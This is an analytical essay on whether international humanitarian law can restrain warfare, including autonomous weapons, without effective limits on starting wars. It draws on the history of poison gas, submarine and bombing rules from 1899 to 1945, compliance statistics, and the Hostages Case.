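# Whether rules on the conduct of AI warfare can hold without limits on going to war

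## The two bodies of law and the question between them

International law regulates war with two sets of rules. Limits on resort (*jus ad bellum*) restrict when a state may use force against another state. Conduct rules (*jus in bello*) govern how armed forces fight once a war is under way, including whom they may attack, which weapons they may use, and how they must treat prisoners and the wounded. These conduct rules are now usually called international humanitarian law (IHL).

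A state can break the rules on going to war while obeying the rules on conduct, or the reverse. If an invading army attacks only soldiers and treats its prisoners well, the invasion is still illegal. If the army that repels it shoots prisoners, those killings are war crimes even though the defence is lawful. The conduct rules bind and protect both armies equally, whoever started the war. This principle is called equal application.

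Most legal work on weapons that pick their own targets concerns the conduct of war. It leaves open whether rules on conduct can work when little restrains the decision to start a war. A similar problem may arise outside war when a government regulates how a company builds a dangerous technology but not whether anyone may build it.

### How the two came apart

Robert Kolb's *Origin of the twin terms jus ad bellum/jus in bello* (1997) showed that lawyers coined the paired terms in the League of Nations era and seldom used them before the late 1940s, though the Latin makes the distinction look ancient.

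Medieval and early modern writers worked instead with a doctrine of just war that was almost entirely about causes. A ruler could fight in defence, to recover property, to collect a debt or to punish a wrong. Thomas Aquinas also required that the ruler have proper authority and a right intention. Kolb explains that a belligerent without a just cause had no rights and counted as a criminal whom the other side might execute. Even the restraints that Hugo Grotius set out in 1625, which at first look like modern conduct rules, applied only to those fighting for a just cause.

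Conduct law became independent when this doctrine declined. Over the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, states came to treat war as a policy instrument they could use at their own discretion. Once lawyers stopped asking who was in the right, they could ask what both sides owed each other during the fighting. Kolb credits Christian Wolff (1749) with first treating those duties as independent of the causes of the war, and Emer de Vattel (1758) with firmly establishing the idea. The major humanitarian treaties came a century later. Henry Dunant saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned for a neutral body to care for the wounded. Yordanova recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* that his campaign led to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 1863 and the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Neither that convention nor the 1868 declaration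 against explosive bullets limited a government's freedom to go to war.

The modern law on the conduct of war took shape when limits on going to war were weakest. This is some evidence that rules on conduct can at least exist without such limits, but we can infer little from it about whether armies obeyed them.

Limits on going to war returned after 1918, with the League's Covenant in 1919, the 1928 pact against war and the United Nations Charter in 1945. Lawyers did not need a pair of names for the two bodies of law until then. Josef Kunz, a jurist of the Vienna school, used both terms in 1934 and may have invented them. Paul Guggenheim's 1949 treatise helped make them standard.

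### The rules in force

The limits on going to war now rest mainly on two articles of the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the organisation's purposes. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the steps needed to restore peace.

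The one further exception is Article 42, which lets the Council itself use force when it considers sanctions and similar measures inadequate. This takes nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it. Some of the states with the largest armed forces can thus prevent the Council from acting against them. A state's unlawful use of force against another is aggression, which is also a crime for which political and military leaders can stand trial.

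Three of the conduct rules matter most for attacks. *Distinction* requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at that time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a hotel may qualify by its use while troops are sleeping in it, but not after they leave. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

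*Proportionality* forbids an attack if its planners expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. This judgement is a forecast. *Precautions in attack* require planners to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Limits on going to war also include a requirement called proportionality, but it differs from the conduct rule of the same name. In self-defence, it restricts the type and amount of force to what the defending state needs to stop the attack. *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, warns against two common misreadings, that the response must equal the original attack in scale and that the requirement covers civilian harm, which is a matter for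 the conduct rule.

*Discussion-Jus in Bello* gives Pearl Harbor as an example. After Japan's attack in December 1941, the United States did not have to balance its losses against Japan's; it could fight a whole war in self-defence. But under today's conduct rule, a commander planning to bomb a port in that war would still have to weigh the civilians likely to die there against the gain from that one attack, and could not include Pearl Harbor in that comparison. Conversely, a state that answers a border skirmish by conquering its neighbour uses disproportionate force, even if each of its strikes hits only soldiers.

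Both sets of rules apply at once. In its 1996 opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, concluded unanimously that a use of nuclear weapons has to satisfy Articles 2(4) and 51 of the UN Charter and should also comply with the law that governs fighting.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, describes the mechanism. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or some other signal, the system compares the readings with a stored "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. It includes landmines, the automatic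 guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and some "loitering" munitions, which circle until they find a target. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and missiles that lock on to a target a person has already chosen.

Unlike autonomous weapons, decision-support systems analyse information or recommend actions while a human formally decides. A program that suggests targets for an officer to approve is a decision-support system, however little time the officer spends on each target. The ICRC's paper does not cover these systems. The distinction matters for any treaty because a ban on autonomous weapons would not apply to software that proposes every target in a war, as long as a person accepts each proposal.

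The ICRC is concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know who or what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The conduct rules require judgements about particular targets in particular circumstances, and the user has to make them all when activating the weapon, for every strike that might follow. This is manageable for a gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea, but much harder for a weapon that looks for utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers, because fleeing civilians drive similar trucks. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, bans those that target people, and limits the rest to narrow uses. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade.

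The paper lists escalation among its concerns, but its legal analysis covers only the conduct of war: distinction, proportionality, precautions and the rules on particular weapons. A government could follow all its recommendations and still use a lawful autonomous weapon in an unlawful war.

### What it means for conduct rules to hold

People who disagree about whether conduct rules "hold" are often talking about different things. The word has at least three senses.

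Conduct rules can hold in two senses. The first is that they remain legally binding. Treaties, court judgments and military manuals are the evidence for this, and a rule can remain binding even while armies break it daily. The second is that armies obey them. Evidence for this must include why forces acted as they did, as well as what they did, because the law has done little to restrain an army that avoids a weapon it considers useless.

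Finally, conduct rules can hold in the sense that they reduce the total harm of war. This is the hardest sense to establish, because it depends on how many wars there are as well as on how each is fought. Total harm is the number of wars multiplied by the average harm per war. If better conduct cuts the average harm by a fraction *r*, total harm falls only if the number of wars grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *r*). If the rules halve the harm per war, twice as many wars cancel the gain. If they cut it by a fifth, a 25 per cent rise in the number of wars is enough to cancel it. This calculation is crude, since one very large war can outweigh many small ones, but it shows that total harm can rise even when everyone fully complies with the rules.

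### How missing limits on resort could undermine conduct rules

*High stakes erode restraint.* A government that believes its country may not survive will look for latitude in the rules, and more governments may come to believe this where little deters attack. The political philosopher Michael Walzer described a "sliding scale" on which a belligerent may do more the more it stands to lose. Thomas Wheatley, a US Army captain who teaches law at West Point, makes a similar argument about the law in *The Myth of Jus ad Bellum–Jus in Bello Purity* (Lieber Institute, 2025). He accepts that a just cause does not exempt a state from the conduct rules. But he argues that what counts as "excessive" civilian harm depends on why a state is fighting, so Ukraine, resisting conquest, may accept more of it than a state on a peacekeeping mission.

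Wheatley's best legal authority is the 1996 opinion, in which the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Some of his other examples are weaker. He cites a treaty exception that lets a state destroy food supplies when defending its own territory, but that exception depends on where the fighting takes place, and a state could rely on it in a war it had started. His article is more useful as evidence of how some officers reason. In *The Cost of Conflation* (Opinio Juris, 2009), Robert Sloane argued that such reasoning had already affected practice, citing the 1999 Kosovo campaign, the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah and the American defence of torture after 2001. He opposed the trend and called his own examples arguable.

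*Cleaner war becomes more frequent.* A government that can attack with few casualties of its own and few civilian deaths faces less political opposition to starting a war. Conduct rules and accurate weapons would then help to remove an informal restraint on going to war, which matters most where legal restraints do not work. The rules may remain binding and armies may obey them, so the damage would appear only in the total harm from more frequent wars. Whether this happens depends on how strongly expected casualties influence the decision to start a war, which is an empirical question.

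*Lawful conduct lends legitimacy to an unlawful war.* Officials who describe each strike as precise and lawful invite the public to conclude that the war is lawful. The drafters of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the law on attacks, tried to prevent this inference by stating in the preamble that nothing in the treaty can be read as "legitimizing or authorizing any act of aggression" (quoted in Abyssinia Law's *Jus ad Bellum Vs Jus in Bell*). The legal point is clear enough, but voters and allied governments don't read the preamble and can still draw the inference. Sloane notes that after 1945 some scholars already feared that a new body of law on conduct would hinder efforts to abolish war.

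*Machines blur the line between starting a war and fighting one.* Conduct law applies once there is an armed conflict. *Just War Theory and the Laws of War as Nonidentical Twins* (2017) observes that law needs yes-or-no standards to separate, for example, armed conflict from lesser violence. If two states on a tense border each switch on a system that fires when its sensors register an attack, one system might fire by mistake. That shot would be an attack under the conduct rules and perhaps also the start of a war that no leader chose. Both proportionality tests would then apply to the same shot, although one is normally used for a whole campaign and the other for a single strike. The ICRC warns of hacking, deceptive signals and unforeseen interactions with enemy systems, any of which could cause such a mistake. Software that advises leaders on whether an attack is under way raises a related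 problem, because Article 51 depends on that judgement.

### The case for keeping them separate

Most international lawyers would dispute that rules on the conduct of war need limits on going to war. The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht wrote in 1953 that the rules of war would "cease to operate" if they depended on which side was fighting legally. The ICRC's *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello* explains that, in practice, each side would claim to be the victim of aggression. On this view, states start unlawful wars fairly often, and conduct rules are useful because they still apply when the limits on going to war have failed. Sloane shares this view but concedes that the separation between the two bodies of law owes more to experience than to logic.

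The argument is strong, but it answers a narrower question. It shows that the *legal force* of conduct rules should not depend on who started a war. It does not show that obedience to them, or their effect on total harm, is independent of how easily states start wars. One can accept equal application completely and still think that armies will break the rules more often where every war looks like a fight for survival. The disagreement that remains is largely about causes, and past cases can test it. Each case has to answer four questions:

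1. What limits on starting applied, and did they restrain anyone?
2. What conduct rules applied?
3. Did the conduct rules hold, and in which of the three senses?
4. What explains the result?

The last causes most of the difficulty. If armies obeyed a rule in a war that nothing had prevented, they may have respected the law, feared retaliation or found the forbidden weapon of little military use. If they broke it, the lack of limits on going to war is only one possible cause, alongside weak enforcement and vague drafting.

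With some adaptation, the questions also apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A limit on starting would be a rule on whether a company may develop a model at all, and conduct rules would cover how it tests, secures and releases the model. The analogy is imperfect because an enemy in war who suffers a breach of the rules can retaliate, while people endangered by a badly run AI project may have no comparable way to respond.

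## Poison gas, submarines and bombing from 1899 to 1945

Two peace conferences at The Hague, in 1899 and 1907, produced detailed rules on how to fight and almost none on whether to fight. A general ban on war followed in 1928. Rules on gas, submarines and bombing were therefore in force during the First World War, when there was no general ban on war, and during the Second, which violated the ban. Comparing the two wars is the closest thing to a historical test of whether rules on conduct can hold without limits on going to war. It is a poor test because there are only two cases, and weapons and governments changed a great deal between them.

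### How free states were to go to war before 1919

According to Kolb's history, by the eighteenth century states had come to treat going to war as a matter for their own discretion. Most textbooks agree. The best-known recent version of this account is *The Internationalists* (2017), by the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro. In what they call the Old World Order, a state could lawfully go to war to enforce any legal right if no court could hear its claim, and it could keep the land it conquered. Starting a war could not be a crime, and neutral states had to treat both sides alike, so they could not lawfully impose sanctions on the attacker.

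Governments gave many legal reasons for going to war. *War Manifestos*, by Hathaway, Holste and colleagues, draws on more than 350 public documents from 1492 to 1945 in which rulers justified their wars. The team counted 1,374 separate claims in 332 of them. Self-defence was the most common, but it made up only 17.5 per cent. Rulers also cited broken treaties (12.4 per cent), injuries to property or life (10.9 per cent), the balance of power (7.9 per cent) and disputed inheritances (6.8 per cent). In 1700 Peter the Great cited the excessive prices merchants had charged his entourage on a visit to Riga as a reason for war.

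The legal historian Agatha Verdebout, in *Rewriting Histories of the Use of Force*, attacks the textbook story, which she calls the "narrative of indifference". Her many examples of it include a textbook that Kolb co-wrote. She points out that most nineteenth-century international lawyers did not think states had an unrestricted right to use force. Johann-Caspar Bluntschli, for example, held that a war was just when the law of nations authorised it. Governments argued in similar terms. After British forces destroyed the American steamboat *Caroline* in 1837, London and Washington corresponded at length about whether this was self-defence. They agreed on the principles but not on whether the facts met them. Defenders of the textbook story reply that these lawyers described the law they wanted, and that governments gave legal reasons out of diplomatic courtesy or as propaganda.

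Mohamed Helal (2023), in *Symposium on Rewriting Histories of the Use of Force*, takes a position between the two. He accepts that the law was not indifferent to war but thinks it mostly permitted it. States could invoke a right of "self-preservation" so broad that it overrode any rule against intervention, and the restraints on that right were largely procedural, such as a duty to try other remedies first. He adds that Latin American states campaigned for a rule against intervention because they did not have one.

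Helal seems closest to the truth, and the two main positions are more alike than they sound. The manifestos support Verdebout's claim that rulers cared about legal justification, but they also suggest that a ruler who wanted a war could nearly always find a justification. A review of *The Internationalists* in *Ethics & International Affairs* objects that the book confuses a ban on force with the consequences of breaking it, and that Grotius had already set out such a ban in the seventeenth century. This may be right as legal history, but a ban without consequences is hard to tell apart from no ban if the question is whether limits on going to war restrained anyone.

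Some limits on going to war existed before 1914, but they were few and narrow, and they did not prevent the First World War. An exchange of manifestos occasionally led to a settlement, as it did between Britain and Spain in 1790. A Hague convention of 1907 barred states from using force to collect contract debts unless the debtor refused arbitration. An 1839 treaty guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, but Germany broke it in August 1914, which gave Britain its stated reason for entering the war.

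### The Kellogg–Briand Pact

The League of Nations Covenant of 1919 mainly required members to delay going to war. They had to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and then wait three months after the decision. The Kellogg–Briand Pact went much further. Its parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy and promised to settle disputes only by peaceful means. Fifteen states, including Germany, Italy and Japan, signed it in Paris on 27 August 1928, and most others soon joined, including the Soviet Union. The pact set up no body to enforce these promises, and several governments put on record that they kept the right of self-defence.

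Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 transformed world politics. In their reply to three reviews of their book, published in *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), they count 1.21 conquests a year before 1928, with an average of about 295,000 square kilometres changing hands annually. After 1948 there were 0.26 conquests a year, and the area fell to about 15,000 square kilometres. They trace the decline to the American refusal, announced in January 1932, to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria, which Secretary of State Henry Stimson based on the pact. If other states would not recognise a conquest, the conqueror could not easily sell what the land produced, and so had less reason to attack.

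The reviewers accept that conquest declined but doubt that the pact caused the decline. John Mueller thinks the First World War had already turned opinion against war and that the pact only recorded this change. Daniel Gorman gives more weight to the Second World War. Stephen Wertheim notes that the pact outlawed aggressive war in general, whereas the statistics concern conquest. Hathaway and Shapiro concede that the pact could not work alone and that some other legal limit would probably have come eventually.

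This dispute matters much more for the years after 1945 than for the years before. By Hathaway and Shapiro's own count, conquests fell only slightly between 1929 and 1948, although the victors reversed nearly all of them after the war. Japan, Italy and Germany all attacked their neighbours after renouncing war. The ban made the Second World War illegal in a way that the First was not, but it did not restrain the states that started it.

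### Gas

The 1899 declaration on gas barred its parties from using projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. It applied only in wars between parties. The Hague Regulations, revised at the 1907 conference, also forbade poison and poisoned weapons.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the French lines. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) recounts that Germany maintained this was lawful because the 1899 Hague declaration covered projectiles and the gas had come from cylinders. Britain replied with its own cylinders at Loos that September. French units at first used gas only a few times, on a small scale and on their own initiative, but French commanders organised its use centrally from the battle of Verdun in 1916. By then both sides were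 firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning the use of poisonous gas in war however an army delivered it. It also banned the use of bacteriological weapons. States could still make and store both until bans on possession came decades later. Many parties, including Britain and France, reserved the right to use gas against any enemy that used it first, so in practice the protocol banned only first use. The United States and Japan signed it but did not ratify it until the 1970s.

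Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol banning gas when Italy invaded in October 1935. From December, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on soldiers and villages. Ethiopia had no gas and hardly any aircraft. The League found that Italy had gone to war illegally and imposed sanctions, but these excluded oil and ended in July 1936. The states that could have enforced the bans on war and gas chose not to, and both bans failed together.

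Japan used gas in China from 1937, again against an army that could not retaliate with gas. In June 1942 President Roosevelt threatened to retaliate if Japan continued. Japan never used gas on any significant scale against American forces.

The main powers in Europe did not use gas against each other in battle, although they had prepared to. Germany had discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936 and made about 12,000 tonnes of it. The Allies had nothing comparable, but they had large stocks of older gases. In December 1943, German bombers attacking the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard bombs, and the gas killed more than 80 servicemen. The Americans had brought the bombs in case Germany used gas first. Moral disgust can hardly explain Hitler's restraint on the battlefield, because his government was murdering Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers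 at the same time.

### Submarines

Under the traditional rules for attacking trade, a warship could stop and search a merchant ship, but could normally sink it only after moving its passengers and crew to safety. These rules suited cruisers but not submarines. A submarine had no room for passengers, and if it surfaced to search a ship, it gave up its concealment and a single gun could sink it.

Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in February 1915. That May a U-boat sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them American. Protests from the United States led Germany to restrict its attacks, but in February 1917 it ordered its submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. Its naval staff expected Britain to give up before American troops could make a difference. The United States declared war in April, and Britain held out.

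The London Protocol of 1936 repeated the traditional rules and expressly applied them to submarines. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather and the nearness of land or another ship made them safe. The requirement did not apply if the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Germany joined that November, so all the main naval powers had accepted the same precise rule by the time war began.

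The rule against sinking merchant ships without warning began to fail on 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, when a German captain sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and against his orders, killing more than a hundred people. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made them part of its naval defence and made it more dangerous for submarines to surface near them. Germany removed its restrictions step by step and in August 1940 declared a zone around Britain in which it would sink ships on sight. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

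When the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats, it had to decide how far the rule still applied. Its 1946 judgment did not convict him for the attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it found that he had broken the protocol by sinking neutral ships without warning in the declared zones. The tribunal also had a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and written evidence from the American admiral Chester Nimitz about the war in the Pacific. Because of this evidence, it did not base any part of Dönitz's sentence on breaches of the law of submarine warfare. He received ten years on other grounds. The rule remained legally binding, although each of these navies had disregarded it when obeying it became a military disadvantage.

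### Bombing

The 1899 conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. The 1907 conference renewed the ban until the end of a third conference, which never met. Germany, France and Russia did not sign the renewal. The 1907 Hague Regulations also forbade the bombardment "by whatever means" of undefended towns. That rule did little to restrict bombing from aircraft, since an enemy city far behind the front is not open for attacking troops to enter and may contain arms factories.

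Lawyers from six countries drafted a code for air warfare at The Hague in 1923. It would have banned bombing to terrorise civilians and limited attacks to listed military objectives. No government adopted it. The disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 also failed to restrict bombing. Banning bombers was difficult while civil airliners could be converted into them, and Britain wanted to keep the right to bomb in its colonial territories. When war broke out in 1939, Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians in undefended cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same.

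Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that month. Britain and Germany showed some restraint towards each other until May 1940, when German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and the British cabinet permitted raids on industry east of the Rhine. In late August German aircraft bombed London, probably by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and in September Germany made London its main target. In February 1942 the British air staff told Bomber Command to aim mainly at the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers. American incendiaries killed roughly 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

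### Restraint as a repeated game

Many political scientists explain this uneven record through reciprocity, meaning that each side restrains itself because it expects the other to answer a violation in kind. The standard model is a repeated game in which each side either restrains itself or violates a rule in every round. Mutual restraint gives each side a payoff of *R*, and mutual violation gives each *P*. A side that violates while its enemy holds back gets *T*, the temptation. Suppose *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1.

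In a single round violation pays, because 5 is more than 3. Now let the rounds continue, and let each side restrain itself until the other violates and then violate for good. A side counts next round's payoff at a fraction *δ* of this round's, the round after at *δ*², and so on. Permanent restraint is then worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Violating now is worth *T* once and *P* in every later round, or *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Comparing the two gives the condition for stable restraint:

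*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With these numbers, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Restraint can last if each side gives the next round at least half as much weight as the current one.

A war for survival can lower that weight. If a government would normally value the next round at 0.9 but thinks it has only an even chance of still existing by then, its effective weight is 0.45, which is too low to sustain restraint. The temptation may also grow, because a violation might prevent defeat. If *T* rises to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75. Britain came close to abandoning restraint in June 1940, when the army's chief, John Dill, proposed using gas on the beaches if Germany invaded, and Churchill supported preparing for it. Some British officers objected strongly, and the invasion never came.

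The model also explains why Italy and Japan used gas where they did. If the victim cannot retaliate, the violator receives 5 in every round instead of 3, so restraint is never worthwhile, however much the violator values future rounds. The situation at sea was similar. Britain depended on imports by ship, but its navy had soon driven most German merchant ships off the oceans, so British submarines had few comparable targets.

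Germany's conduct in 1945 is harder to explain. Its government was about to collapse and had tonnes of nerve agent in store, yet it did not use it. Perhaps its leaders feared that Allied bombers would retaliate against German cities within days, or believed that the Allies had nerve agents too. By then Germany also had little fuel and few aircraft to deliver the gas. Any of these reasons would explain why Germany held back, which is a reason not to count this case as a success for the model.

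In the game-theoretic model, an unenforced ban on war does not change what a government gains from a violation, how much retaliation harms it or how likely it is to survive. On this account, the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 gave no one a new reason to obey the rules on conduct.

### The statistical evidence

Three weapons and two world wars are too few cases to settle much, so Morrow and his colleague Hyeran Jo assembled data on all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They split each war into pairs of enemies and coded how each side treated the other on nine issues, including gas, bombing, conduct at sea and prisoners. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are separate cases. The coders scored how serious and how frequent the violations were and combined the two scores into four levels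 of compliance.

Of 947 cases with evidence to code, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance and 21 per cent low compliance. In the other 6 per cent, the side ignored the rule altogether. Enemies tended to behave alike. The two sides were at the same level of compliance in 580 of 1,066 paired cases, and they were more than one level apart in only 76.

Compliance depended on the issue as much as on anything else. It was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians, with conduct at sea and bombing in between. Morrow explains this order by who can break each rule. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, so a gas attack is almost certainly ordered from above, and the enemy can respond to it as policy. But any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a prisoner, and retaliation spreads because the enemy cannot easily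 tell such individual crimes from policy. The same problem arose at sea with the *Athenia*, when a submarine captain's mistake looked like his government's decision.

Ratification alone made little difference. When both sides had ratified a treaty, however, they responded more strongly to each other's violations, and somewhat more of them complied fully. Democracies complied more if they had ratified the relevant treaty and had the worst record if they had not. That poor record is partly due to bombing, because democracies ran most of the large bombing campaigns and Morrow counts bombing as an area without any treaty in force (he leaves out the balloon declarations).

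Two other results are relevant to the argument that high stakes erode restraint: compliance was worse in more intense wars, measured by battle deaths relative to population, and among losing sides. Both effects were smaller than those of reciprocity and the issue being regulated. But Morrow's model also predicts that first violations come early, when an advantage is worth most, and that a late first violation is more likely to come from the winning side, which has little left to fear. His later book, *Order within anarchy*, reports that violations do occur early. This is evidence against the idea that desperate losers abandon the rules at the end, but it is compatible with a government seeing the war as a fight for survival from the first day.

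Morrow also found little evidence that states regularly retaliate for a violation on one issue by committing a violation on another. This helps explain how Germany and the Soviet Union could fight each other without using gas while millions of prisoners died in their camps.

The data have large gaps. For some issues with no evidence, the coders assumed typical behaviour, and they assumed that a side had not used gas if the specialist histories mentioned none. Each case covers a whole war, so the data cannot show who retaliated for what. Four days of fighting between Germany and the Netherlands count as much as four years between Germany and the Soviet Union, which is partly why compliance on bombing looks fairly good despite the enormous death toll. Morrow tested whether treaties, type of government, power and intensity affected compliance, but he did not test whether the legality of the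 war itself did.

In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco examined whether states that have signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately kill fewer civilians. They analysed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that they do. This was true of democracies too, and of wars in which both sides had signed. The killing depended instead on strategy. States killed civilians when they thought it would force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production, and they killed more in long wars of attrition and when they had expansive aims.

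These results conflict less with Morrow's than they seem to. Morrow measures compliance across many rules, including some that restrained most armies, and finds it worst on the treatment of civilians. Valentino, Huth and Croco count civilian deaths, which matter more for judging total harm, and their results are more discouraging. Alexander Downes made the related argument in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) that governments target civilians when they are desperate in a war of attrition or want to annex the land where those civilians live.

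Outside pressure may lead states to spare civilians. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* argues that they do so when they expect other countries to coerce them if they don't. Italy had good reason not to expect such coercion when it fought in Ethiopia.

### Military culture as a rival explanation

Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), compared the same three kinds of warfare in the Second World War and concluded that each armed service's beliefs about how to win explained states' conduct better than law or fear of retaliation did. The German navy regarded the submarine as a weapon against trade and prepared to use it that way, whatever the protocol required. British admirals thought mainly in terms of battleships. The Royal Air Force had built its identity on bombing the enemy's homeland, while the Luftwaffe had trained largely to support the army. The German and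 British armies planned little use of gas, and German officers who wanted to advance quickly did not want to cross contaminated ground.

Legro's argument fits the order of events better than the view that clear rules produce restraint. On that view, the submarine rules should have lasted longest, since they were the most precise and every main navy had accepted them, but they broke down first. His theory also explains why Britain adopted a deliberate strategy of attacking cities even though Germany could bomb British cities in return.

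But a service's culture is hard to separate from its judgement of what works. An army may ignore gas because gas is unreliable, or because it expects gas in return. Culture also does not explain why Italy and Japan used gas against enemies who had none but not against those who had plenty. Fear of retaliation seems to explain better where states used gas, and culture how quickly the limits on bombing and submarines broke down.

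### Before and after the ban on war

The usual casualty estimates, many of them rough, do not show that armies' conduct improved between the two world wars. It should have improved if outlawing war had made armies fight more lawfully.

| | First World War | 1935 to 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | About 1.3 million casualties, including some 90,000 dead | Perhaps 15,000 casualties in Ethiopia and 80,000 in China, where about 10,000 died; very few in battle in Europe |
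| Attacks on merchant ships | About 15,000 British merchant seamen dead | About 30,000 British merchant seamen dead |
| Bombing | About 1,400 dead in Britain | About 60,000 dead in Britain, 350,000 to 600,000 in Germany and at least 300,000 in Japan |

Gas use fell sharply, while attacks on merchant ships and cities grew worse. Better aircraft explain much of the increase in bombing, since those of 1915 could not have destroyed Hamburg. The Geneva Protocol may have contributed to the decline in gas use by giving both sides one clear rule to monitor. The Kellogg–Briand Pact had no obvious effect on any of the three.

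The record is equally hard to reconcile with the view that conduct rules cannot hold unless limits on going to war work. Germany started the Second World War illegally, and several governments believed their countries might not survive it, yet the main powers in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield in nearly six years of fighting. This restraint held where commanders controlled the weapon, the enemy could retaliate, and the generals had little desire to use it. But the gain was modest. Gas caused only about one in a hundred military deaths even in the First World War, and the Second World War killed at least 60 million people with almost no use of gas in battle.

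States did not enforce any ban on war before 1945, so the period offers no test of whether an enforced ban would have reduced suffering. The strongest reason to think it would have is the finding that civilians die in the largest numbers in long wars of attrition and wars of conquest. A ban that prevented such wars would have spared those civilians, even if armies had behaved no better in the wars that remained.

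## The same rules for aggressor and defender since 1945

The Nuremberg trials treated starting a war as a crime. This raised a problem that earlier lawyers at The Hague had not faced, because if an invasion is criminal, it is not obvious why the invading soldiers should have the same rights as the soldiers who resist them.

### The Hostages Case

An American military tribunal at Nuremberg dealt with this problem in the Hostages Case, the trial of Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other German commanders from July 1947 to February 1948. Their troops had occupied Yugoslavia, Greece, Albania and Norway and killed thousands of civilians in reprisal for attacks by partisans. German orders in Serbia required up to a hundred executions for each German soldier killed.

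According to the extracts in the ICRC's *The Hostages Trial*, the prosecutors argued that because the war was illegal, everything the occupiers did was a crime and every attack on them was legitimate defence. They asked whether a state could wage aggressive war and still demand that its victims observe duties "owed only to a lawful occupant". The judges accepted for the sake of argument that the invasions of Yugoslavia and Greece had broken the Kellogg–Briand Pact and were criminal, but they rejected the prosecutors' conclusion. They held that international law makes "no distinction between a lawful and an unlawful occupant" when it sets out what occupier and population owe each other.

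The ruling was hard on the people Germany had invaded. The judges held that most of the partisans did not qualify as lawful fighters, so the Germans could execute those they captured. They also thought that an occupier might lawfully execute hostages as a last resort, which the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibited the following year. But separating the rules on conduct from the legality of the invasion also made List easier to convict, because the prosecution did not have to connect him with the decision to invade. It only had to show that his subordinates had reported thousands of unlawful killings to him and that he had done nothing to stop them. He received a life sentence.

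### Lauterpacht's argument

To support their ruling, the judges quoted the standard British textbook, *Oppenheim's International Law*, in an edition by Hersch Lauterpacht. He gave the full argument in a 1953 article, *The Limits of the Operation of the Law of War*. The year before, a committee of the American Society of International Law had proposed that United Nations forces, then fighting in Korea, should select the laws of war that suited their purposes instead of accepting all of them.

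Lauterpacht argued that the same rules should apply to both sides, partly because each would claim to be the victim, but also even if the Security Council had named the aggressor and everyone agreed. An aggressor's army with duties but no rights would have little reason to spare its prisoners, since its own captured soldiers could expect no protection in return. The people who suffered would mostly be soldiers and civilians who had no say in the invasion. Most conduct rules exist to protect individuals, and Lauterpacht did not think a government's crime was a reason to withdraw that protection.

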